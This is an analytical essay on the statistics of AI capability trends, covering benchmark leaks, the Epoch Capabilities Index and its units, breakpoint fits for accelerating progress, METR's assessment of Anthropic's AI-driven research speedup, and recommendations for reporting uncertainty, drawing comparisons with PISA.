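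Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record rose in six months. This is not an estimate of how much leaks inflated the trend, because earlier models may have memorized some of the tasks too. But the two faults do not cancel out over time, because the ceiling is fixed while newer models have had more opportunity to learn the answers. A model that has learned enough of them can score above the ceiling.

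OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it for flaws too.

Questions that developers can't see make it possible to test for leaks. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI withholds the other 53. According to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. But on Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant.

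That is reassuring but weak evidence. With only 53 held-out problems, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a substantial leak. These results also predate the benchmark's correction, and the two groups may have contained different shares of faulty problems.

A stronger design would add fresh tasks of the same kind and give both sets to old and new models. If only the newer models do better on the published tasks than on the fresh ones, exposure is the likely reason. If all models do, the fresh tasks are probably harder. Finding faulty tests requires human reviewers, who should check a random sample of all tasks, including those that models pass.

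### One ability or several

Epoch AI's reason for using a single index, the ECI, is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The ECI had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, although this is partly circular because the index includes them.

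These correlations depend on which models are in the sample, as Epoch points out. Suppose a model's result on each of two benchmarks is the sum of general progress and a strength specific to that benchmark, where the specific strengths have a standard deviation of 1. Among models from several years, general progress might have a standard deviation of 2, which gives a correlation of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Among models from the same few months, it might have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a correlation of only 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2, even though the benchmarks are the same.

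A median of 0.68 therefore supports the claim that AI has improved across the board since 2023, but it is much weaker evidence on whether one number can rank today's leading models. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, for example, GPT-6 Astra holds the record on the mathematics index with 170 points but scores 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

High correlations can't rule out different rates of progress either. Suppose mathematics improves by a steady 20 points a year and writing by a steady 8. An index that weights them equally rises by 14 points a year. If benchmark makers then concentrate on mathematics until it has 80% of the weight, the index rises by 17.6 points a year. Progress seems to have sped up by a quarter, although neither skill is improving faster. Resampling the current benchmarks would produce draws with roughly the current mix, so it wouldn't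 reveal that the mix had changed.

The independent refit of the ECI with four axes shows the problem more clearly because it includes people. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single axis has to place people either above or below those models, so it wrongly predicts which group does better on one of the two tests.

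With separate axes, leading models were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge, while experts still led on abstract puzzles at the end of August 2026. The second result may already be out of date, because days later ARC Prize found that Astra, in the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. But those players were members of the public, not experts.

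The four-axis version also predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and getting a reasonably stable answer required assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to be better than their predecessors. The evidence that one axis is too few is therefore stronger than the evidence for these particular four. The assumption about model families also makes this version a poor test of whether progress has sped up.

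A fixed basket, like the one in a consumer price index, would correct for a changing mix of test categories. An evaluator would estimate a separate trend for each category and combine the trends using constant weights. This works only if models from the whole period have scores in every category, so evaluators would have to run many of the missing combinations of model and category.

### The shape of the scale

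Even perfect tests of a single ability would leave a question about units. Suppose three models come out a year apart, with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. The table shows these values and two transformations that keep the models in the same order:

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Exponential, 2ˣ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
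| Logarithmic, ln x | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.6 |

Progress is steady on the first scale, twice as fast in the second year on the exponential scale, and slower in the second year on the logarithmic scale. Shifting or stretching a whole scale evenly does not change the ratio of the slopes, but the exponential and logarithmic transformations stretch one end more than the other. The models rank in the same order on all three scales, so comparing which model is better cannot show which scale is right.

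The choice between minutes and doublings also changes how large a step looks in real data. METR's later estimates put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 53 minutes, slightly below the January figure, and Opus 4.6's at 11 hours 59 minutes. Measured in minutes, the step between them is larger than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5, but it accounts for 1.3 of the about 14 doublings since GPT-2.

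Critics of capability trends conclude that AI has no good y-axis. Calling progress faster or slower requires a scale on which every unit means the same amount of improvement, like degrees on a thermometer. In the ECI, the units come from the S-curve, which makes a rise in score from 50% to 73% the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Epoch assumes that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and slope. If one assumes only that more capable models never have lower expected scores, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

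The critics' second objection is that even if the S-curve were exactly right, the scale would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, which need not be proportional to anything people care about. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but few people would call them 50% better.

One reply is that a scale's units can be justified by what the scale predicts. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly as it warms. Scientists settled on a better scale by improving the instruments and the theory of heat together. Similarly, if the share of programming jobs that need human repair halved with every 10-point increase in ECI, at the bottom of the scale as well as the top, that would be a good reason to treat those steps as equal.

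However, the prediction has to be about something outside the scale. A straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon is the same forecast as an exponential curve in minutes, so accurate forecasts of time horizons can't be evidence for one scale over the other. The choice of outside measure also matters. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment have been much harder to detect, so a scale fitted to revenue would have a different shape from one fitted to jobs.

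The reply therefore works for claims about a stated outcome, such as the length of software tasks a model can complete, but not for the claim that capability as such has sped up. Researchers can at least measure how much a result depends on the curve's shape by refitting the index with several S-curves, including lopsided ones, and reporting the slope ratio for each. To anchor the units, they would also need to track an outside outcome, such as hours of human repair work, across models from the whole period.

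Some comparisons over time don't depend on the units in which scores are expressed. If a leading model reaches a certain score in March and the best freely downloadable model reaches it in November, the lag is eight months. Any transformation that preserves the order of models changes both scores to the same new value and doesn't change the dates. A claim that this lag has shrunk from twelve months to eight is therefore unaffected by the choice of units, although it still requires that both models were given the same test under the same conditions.

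## Whether the claim of faster progress survives

The claim that frontier progress nearly doubled in pace in 2024 comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI, which used data up to December 2025. AI models have clearly improved faster since 2024 than in the year after GPT-4, but the factor of nearly two is poorly supported because it depends on four models from 2021 and 2022 whose scores are very uncertain. Anthropic, which has a safety threshold for research that AI has dramatically sped up, now uses a similar ratio in its decisions.

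### The first analysis

Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, so that it covered 149 models, 17 of them record-setting. Every record-setting model had at least four benchmark scores. Epoch then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
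| Slope before the breakpoint (points a year) | 8.3 | 6–11 |
| Slope after the breakpoint (points a year) | 15.5 | 13–18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 – 19 August 2024 |

A similar fit to METR's time horizons put a speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as one without, so Epoch compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both combine a measure of the fit's errors with a penalty for each parameter, and lower is better. Adding the bend reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch converts these differences into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend.

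Epoch also resampled the 17 frontier points with replacement 2,000 times. The bend had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. Neither percentage is the probability that the bend is real. Each resample contains only about 11 different points on average, and both criteria are calculated as if the copies were new evidence. Interpreting the 90% also requires knowing how often the bend would have the better AIC on data simulated from a straight trend.

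The intervals in the table probably leave out the index's linking error, because Epoch apparently kept each model's ECI value fixed while resampling.

### A slow year, not a slow era

The 8.3 points a year before the breakpoint average two very different periods. The records in Epoch's table give these rates:

| From | To | Gain in points | Points a year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gopher (December 2021) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 21.8 | 17 |
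| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 26.7 | 17 |

At face value, progress was fast, almost stopped for a year after GPT-4, and then returned to its earlier pace. Two straight lines can't show this pattern, which differs from a steady slow period followed by a fast one.

The first row is uncertain, however. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. Gopher, an early DeepMind model, has a score of 104 with a 90% interval from 82 to 110, and GPT-3.5 has a score of 119 with an interval from 104 to 122. The errors in these scores are probably correlated, because the same few old benchmarks link all the early models to later ones.

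If the four records from before 2023 are all 10 points too high and everything else is right, the slopes become 12.8 points a year before the April 2024 breakpoint and 15.0 after it, and their ratio falls from 1.85 to 1.2. If the four are 14 points too high, the speed-up disappears. An error of that size is possible. For three of the four models, the published interval extends much further down than up.

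Leaving the four models out instead makes the speed-up larger. The remaining 13 records give 2.7 points a year before April 2024 and 16.2 after it, a sixfold increase. Epoch says that its conclusions don't change substantially without the pre-2023 data. That is true of the direction, but the ratio can be anything from 1 to 6 depending on how one treats four old models, so the published interval of 1.3 to 3.1 is too narrow.

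### The cost of searching for a date

An ordinary significance test would be valid if April 2024 had been chosen in advance as the date of the bend. Adding a bend there reduces the squared error of a single straight line by 42%. By that test, with 17 points, chance alone would produce an improvement that large about 0.7% of the time.

But Epoch tried 5,000 dates, and each one is another chance to mistake noise for a bend. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so together they act more like six separate tests. The search raises the chance of a false alarm to roughly 4%.

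That estimate assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, which they aren't. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for three quarters of the squared error around the bent line. AIC also penalizes extra parameters too little when there are few data points, and the usual correction for small samples cuts the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 2. On their own, the 17 points are only weak evidence for a bend.

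### Eight curves and four measures

A second study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), addressed several of these weaknesses. It tested eight curves instead of two: a straight line, a line with a possible breakpoint, five smooth accelerating curves, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

Epoch also judged the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them, so a curve with an extra bend could not score better just by fitting noise in the earlier data. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again at each step. The main measure was the typical error over the next six months, a horizon Epoch had chosen beforehand.

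Epoch applied the test to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the first three. For these, the pair of lines gave the best predictions, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several of the smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

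On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a change.

The three positive results are also not fully independent. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index, and all three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

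Epoch repeated the analysis with daily values of the record, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress, and also with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same, so the pattern is unlikely to result from how companies time and name their releases.

### Reasoning models against the rest

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis uses two trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and starts with GPT-4, which leaves out the problematic early models. Its published trend values rise by 14.2 points a year for reasoning models and 6.4 for the others, a ratio of 2.2. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

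Epoch took a 90% interval for each rate from its 500 bootstrap refits. The widening of its published forecast bands implies intervals of very roughly 12 to 18 points a year for reasoning models and 3 to 9 for the others. Treating the record scores as exact and using only their scatter around the fitted lines gives 13 to 15 and 4 to 9. The two groups' ranges don't overlap in either calculation, but both calculations include little or none of the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

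The separate line for reasoning models was proposed in hindsight. The first analysis had looked for a date when the trend changed, without regard to the type of model. The April study then compared eight curves and found that splitting the models by type predicted best. The prediction test only partly guards against hindsight, because it estimates the slopes from earlier data but the people who proposed the split already knew what had happened. Nobody could have fitted a line for reasoning models in June 2024, because there were none yet.

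Epoch AI also had to simplify when it sorted the models, counting everything up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and everything later as reasoning. This makes little difference to the rates. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025 without reasoning training, would have set a new record for the slower, non-reasoning group, but adding it raises that group's rate only from 6.4 to 7.0.

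A bigger difficulty for the reasoning explanation is that progress also sped up among non-reasoning models. Their record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the next eleven months. Later models may have benefited from training on the output of reasoning models, but much of the rise came too early for that. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in late September, the record was already rising at 11 points a year.

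The slower group's 6.4 points a year is therefore another average of a flat period and a steep one. Ordinary models gained 11 points a year after April 2024, and reasoning models progressed about 1.3 times as fast as that, not 2.2 times. Reasoning models also brought the initial jump. The first analysis is consistent with ordinary models speeding up before reasoning models appeared, since its 90% interval for the breakpoint ends in August 2024, three weeks before the first reasoning models. It doesn't prove this, because its fitted lines have to meet at the breakpoint, which makes a sudden jump look like an earlier bend.

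### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

The September analysis used data from 1 September, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend gives 165.3 for 3 September, and the 90% range for the next record-setting model is 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch's figures for Astra that month were 166 and 167, close to the trend value and within the range.

The forecast could hardly have been too high, though, because the existing record was 162.5 and any new record would be above the bottom of the forecast range. The test extended less than three months past the last model used in the fit, and the forecast would have failed only if the record had jumped by more than 8 points.

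The first analysis allows a more demanding test because its data stop in December 2025, nine months before Astra's release. Extended to the release date, its bent line predicts a score of 166.6. A single straight line through the same 17 records predicts 159.5, with a 90% range of about 152 to 167, so Astra's score is at the very top of that range. The two editions of the index differ by about a point, which is too little to change the result. Astra's score is better evidence for the bend than anything in the original fit.

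Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November fits the September trend less well. It is about 6 points above the trend and near the top of the forecast range for that month. The gap could reflect faster progress or a record score that was high by chance. Epoch had also switched to the Bayesian version by then, so part of the gap may come from the change of scale.

### How Anthropic uses the slope

Anthropic checks whether its own models' scores have started rising faster because it wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic splits the trend at a particular earlier model, fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

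The method gave a high value for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that in Anthropic's analysis, with the split at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Anthropic calculated the ratio for several splits, and the choice of split affects the result much as it does in Epoch's search for a breakpoint.

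A ratio like this depends heavily on the newest model, because the later line covers only a few months. Anthropic put Mythos Preview almost 6 points above the earlier trend, but its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, only about 1 point above that trend. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a record and left the ratio unchanged.

Epoch's public table allows a rough outside check of the claim. The scores of Anthropic's record-setting models in the table rose by 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Scores for the five record-setting models since then, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rose by 18.5 points a year, 1.4 times as fast. Without Fable 5, the ratio is 1.1. The public models alone therefore can't establish that Anthropic has sped up.

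The two indices also test different things. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. If so, Anthropic's models could show faster progress on one index and not on the other without either index being wrong.

A high ratio doesn't by itself cross Anthropic's threshold, which concerns acceleration that AI has caused. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research staff. Later cards reported higher ratios. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the speed-up was 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures come from the same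 index and many of the same models, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### METR's assessment

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR examined the question from inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

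In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's plainer version of its 1.9 ratio, that Anthropic gained as much on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower end matters most, because a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

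When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch's public data give a similar figure for the industry. Separate lines fitted to its 13 reasoning records rise by 12.7 points a year up to October 2025 and by 17.4 after that, a ratio of 1.4. The 4.7-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 from scatter alone, and linking error adds more uncertainty, so the difference is weak evidence for a second acceleration.

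Much of METR's case depends on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because of such models. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate hadn't otherwise changed.

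Unreleased models add useful data points at the end of the series, but the comparison is fair only if they are dated the same way as released models. Suppose older models are dated by their release and the newest by the end of their training. If companies usually take two months to release a finished model, that mismatch alone would make the last year's progress look 20% faster.

Infobae lists two further reservations from METR. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration. The flat year in Epoch's data creates the same problem.

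### From faster progress to AI-driven progress

METR was confident that training compute growth had not sped up and so couldn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. METR based this judgment on interviews, surveys and internal data, not on a statistical fit.

In informal Slack polls, staff with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The difference between 12 and 1.9 suggests METR was right to be cautious.

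Attribution matters because the estimated speedup is close to the threshold of two. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

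None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below two. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either. If 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration came from AI, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7, and if only half did, about 1.5. A company that used two as a strict threshold would be basing its decision on noise.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) took the uncertainty into account. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey's small sample and wording. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further than the review;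 thezvi quotes her as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic's position is close to METR's. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He defends the redactions by arguing that the details would help others go faster, and he promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled how large the effect is.

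### Sign, size, date and cause

The claim of faster progress holds up for the period since GPT-4. In the September data, the two rates would be equal only if GPT-4's true score were about 108 instead of 126, which would put it slightly below LLaMA-65B, a far weaker model of the same period. It is unclear whether progress since 2024 has been faster than in 2021 and 2022, because the early scores suggest a similar pace but are too uncertain to settle the question.

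The size of the speedup is poorly known. Moving GPT-4 alone from the bottom to the top of its 90% interval changes the September ratio from 1.6 to 3.0, and other errors add to the uncertainty. "Nearly doubled" is a fair central estimate for the change from the slow stretch to the fast one, but it is too uncertain to use as a constant in forecasts.

The change probably happened in 2024, but any particular month is a guess. The estimated date is April in Epoch's first fit, September in the split by type of model, and October in METR's time horizons. With so few records, a jump, a bend and a gradual acceleration would look much alike.

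The evidence on what caused the 2024 acceleration is even weaker. Reasoning models arrived at about the time it began and started well above non-reasoning models. But non-reasoning models had already sped up by then, and Epoch AI notes that developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same months. The effects of these changes can't be separated using the capability trend.

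Anthropic's more recent acceleration is probably real on tasks that are easy to check, though some of METR's analysis choices allow a ratio as low as 1.1. METR's informed opinion is that AI caused most of the acceleration, but this rests largely on evidence outsiders can't examine.

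## How to report a capability trend with its error

PISA publishes an error for the comparison between two rounds. Epoch AI and METR publish an interval for each model, but most claims about AI progress compare two models or two periods. Readers can't calculate the error of a difference from the two intervals alone, because the models' errors are correlated.

### What publishers give readers today

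The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) lists a linking error for each pair of rounds and includes it in the standard error of every change in score. The OECD fits a curved trend only for countries with at least five comparable assessments, because a curve through fewer points would mostly fit noise. It calculates trends in the OECD average over a fixed set of countries, so that a new member can't change the average just by joining.

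In its rankings, OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* lists next to each country's average the countries whose averages are not significantly different. The United States scored 502 in science, and its list has 13 countries, from the United Kingdom at 511 to Belgium at 490. In the chart of long-run trends, white dots mark earlier averages that can't be distinguished from the 2025 result. The UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England* advises caution about rank order because the order would probably change if pupils took the test again.

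Publishers of AI capability estimates use different intervals. Epoch gives 90% intervals for the ECI, and METR gives 95% intervals for time horizons. For benchmarks that Epoch runs itself, the page *Epoch AI* describes charts that show one standard error on each side of the estimate. An estimate with a standard error of 2 points would have a range 4 points wide on those charts, 6.6 points wide at 90% and 7.8 points wide at 95%.

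Comparing two models properly requires joint draws, in which each repetition of the analysis produces a value for every model. Epoch AI generates these for the Bayesian ECI but reports each model's mean and interval. Neither its documentation nor the description of the downloadable data behind its September chart mentions published joint draws. METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so the bootstrap produces no joint draws.

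Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has a simpler index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines the index as the average of four equally weighted categories. The company lists the number of questions and repeats for every test, which helps readers judge the sampling error.

Artificial Analysis also changes its tests often. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1. In September, after the company had upgraded one test and added another, the same model scored 51 on version 4.3. The change of version therefore lowered its score by 12 points, six times the gap between Opus 5 and the two leading models, which scored 53 on the new version. An interval based on repeated runs would not cover that drop, so anyone quoting a score has to give the version.

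Freezing parts of an index helps. Sebastian Raschka notes that version 5.0 of the company's index uses a frozen rating for one component of the official total, even though the rating on the company's website can keep changing.

### A near tie and a huge gain

In Epoch's September table, Claude Fable 5 replaced GPT-5.5 Pro as the record holder, with an ECI of 162.48 against 161.71. The gap of 0.77 points equals about 20 days of progress at 14 points a year.

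A 90% interval is about 3.29 standard errors wide. Fable 5's interval runs from 159.33 to 165.76, which gives a standard error of 1.95. GPT-5.5 Pro's runs from 158.95 to 164.88, which gives 1.80. The standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the result is 2.7 points, more than three times the gap.

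The real correlation is probably positive, because the two scores depend on shared benchmarks and both models are about 12 points above GPT-5, the upper reference model. The table shows how much this matters, assuming bell-shaped errors:

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | 90% interval for the gap | Probability that Fable 5 is ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.7 | −3.6 to 5.1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | −2.3 to 3.9 | 66% |
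| 0.8 | 1.2 | −1.2 to 2.7 | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.8 | 90% |

The probability that Fable 5 was the better model would reach 95% only if the correlation were above 0.97. Its published score is a new record, but on this evidence the two models are roughly tied. Calculating the actual probability would require the joint draws.

Most records on the ECI are like this. Thirteen reasoning models have set records, and if their errors were independent, only the first of the 12 steps between them, from o1-mini to o1, would be significant at the 95% level. Positively correlated errors would make some of the other steps significant too. Epoch could use PISA's white dots to mark the records that can't be distinguished from the one before.

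The comparison between GPT-4 and Fable 5 is much easier. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.19, with an interval from 120.78 to 130.06, which implies a standard error of about 2.8. Fable 5 scores 36.3 points higher. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of this gain is 3.4 points, less than a tenth of the gain.

The correlation could be negative here, because GPT-4 is below both reference models and Fable 5 is above both. But even if the two errors always went in opposite directions, the standard error would be only 4.8 points, and the gain would still be 7.6 times that.

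The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the gain is 31 to 42 points, or 9 to 13 points a year over the 39 months between the two releases. This interval leaves out most of the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

### What the US standards institute recommends

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued two documents on the subject in early 2026. The first is a draft guide to running automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors. It also warns that a higher reasoning-effort setting can inflate a model's results, and that models with internet access may find the answers online.

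One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argues that evaluators should report reliability as well as accuracy. Two models can both average 80% while one solves the same tasks every time and the other solves different ones on each run. *NIST benchmark reliability* draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models but describes its findings as preliminary.

The second document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is more technical. NIST warns in its summary that some common methods produce invalid estimates of uncertainty. One reason is that evaluators don't specify what they are estimating. According to Executive Gov, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

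Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no error. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across the whole pool, is estimated at 80% with a standard error of 4 points. The choice between these measures is the same as in the old dispute over whether PISA's reading items matter in themselves or represent reading in general.

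NIST points out that the two quantities need different methods. It tested simple averages against generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions closely related to IRT and can estimate each question's difficulty. The tests used simulated data and results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. When the analyst specified the regressions well, they estimated generalized accuracy correctly and used the data more efficiently than simple averages.

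Neither kind of accuracy accounts for linking error, because both describe performance on one benchmark's type of question. A publisher could follow this advice for every score in the ECI and still leave out the error from linking the benchmarks.

### A template, filled in for one trend

The practices of PISA, Epoch and METR can be combined in a short table. The example is Epoch's September trend for reasoning models:

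| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity and window | Annual rise in the record ECI among reasoning models, from o1-mini (12 September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026), based on 13 record-setting models |
| Estimate | 14.2 points a year, from a straight line |
| Sampling error | Standard error of about 0.6 points a year, from the scatter of the records around the line |
| Linking error | **Unknown.** Epoch's 500 refits imply an interval of very roughly 12 to 18 points a year, but Epoch doesn't specify what they redraw |
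| Results under other reasonable choices | Leaving out any one record: 13.8 to 14.6. Separate lines up to and after October 2025: 12.7 and 17.4. A different S-curve: **unknown** |
| Systematic shifts not quantified | Training aimed at well-known benchmarks, leaked or faulty questions, differences in test set-up, changes in the mix of benchmarks |
| Data edition | ECI data as of 1 September 2026, without models from before 2023 and before the switch to the Bayesian version |

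The first entry needs the most care when the trend is in time horizons, because a time horizon means little without the type of task. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. Time horizons may not suit some kinds of work at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the model's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly track the hours of work.

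The unknown linking error may well be the largest error in the example. When Ho and colleagues refitted the original index on random subsets of benchmarks, the spread of the results corresponded to a standard error of about 10% of the rate. If the same percentage applied here, the choice of benchmarks would add a standard error of 1.4 points a year, more than twice the standard error from scatter. The combined standard error would be 1.5 points a year. This estimate is rough because Epoch has since changed the data and the result depends on how many benchmarks each refit leaves out.

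Dropping any single record hardly changes the slope, so the trend doesn't depend on one lucky model. This check doesn't test the effect of the benchmarks, which stay the same whichever record is dropped. A more ambitious check would replace the single scale with several, as *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does.

Listing systematic shifts is useful even when nobody can quantify them. For example, METR says in its note that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if researchers consistently overestimated or underestimated the lengths of the longer tasks.

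The OECD also investigates possible shifts. Average reading scores fell by about 14 points between 2022 and 2025, and its analysts checked whether this could be a measurement artefact. They concluded that it was unlikely, because success rates had fallen fastest on tasks with longer texts, and a country's trend in reading, relative to other countries, was closely related to its trend in mathematics and science.

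Still, the same analysis found that pupils in most countries reported making less effort on the PISA test than in 2018 or 2022. The share giving fast, wrong answers to simple statements rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11%. A pupil who can read just as well but doesn't try will get a lower score, so part of the fall could reflect less effort rather than less skill. In AI evaluations, a higher reasoning effort setting can raise a score without any change in the model, which is a good reason to record the setting with every score.

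### What it would cost

Epoch could easily publish joint draws because it already has them. The September table lists about 230 models, so a file with 4,000 draws for each would contain fewer than a million numbers, which any laptop can handle.

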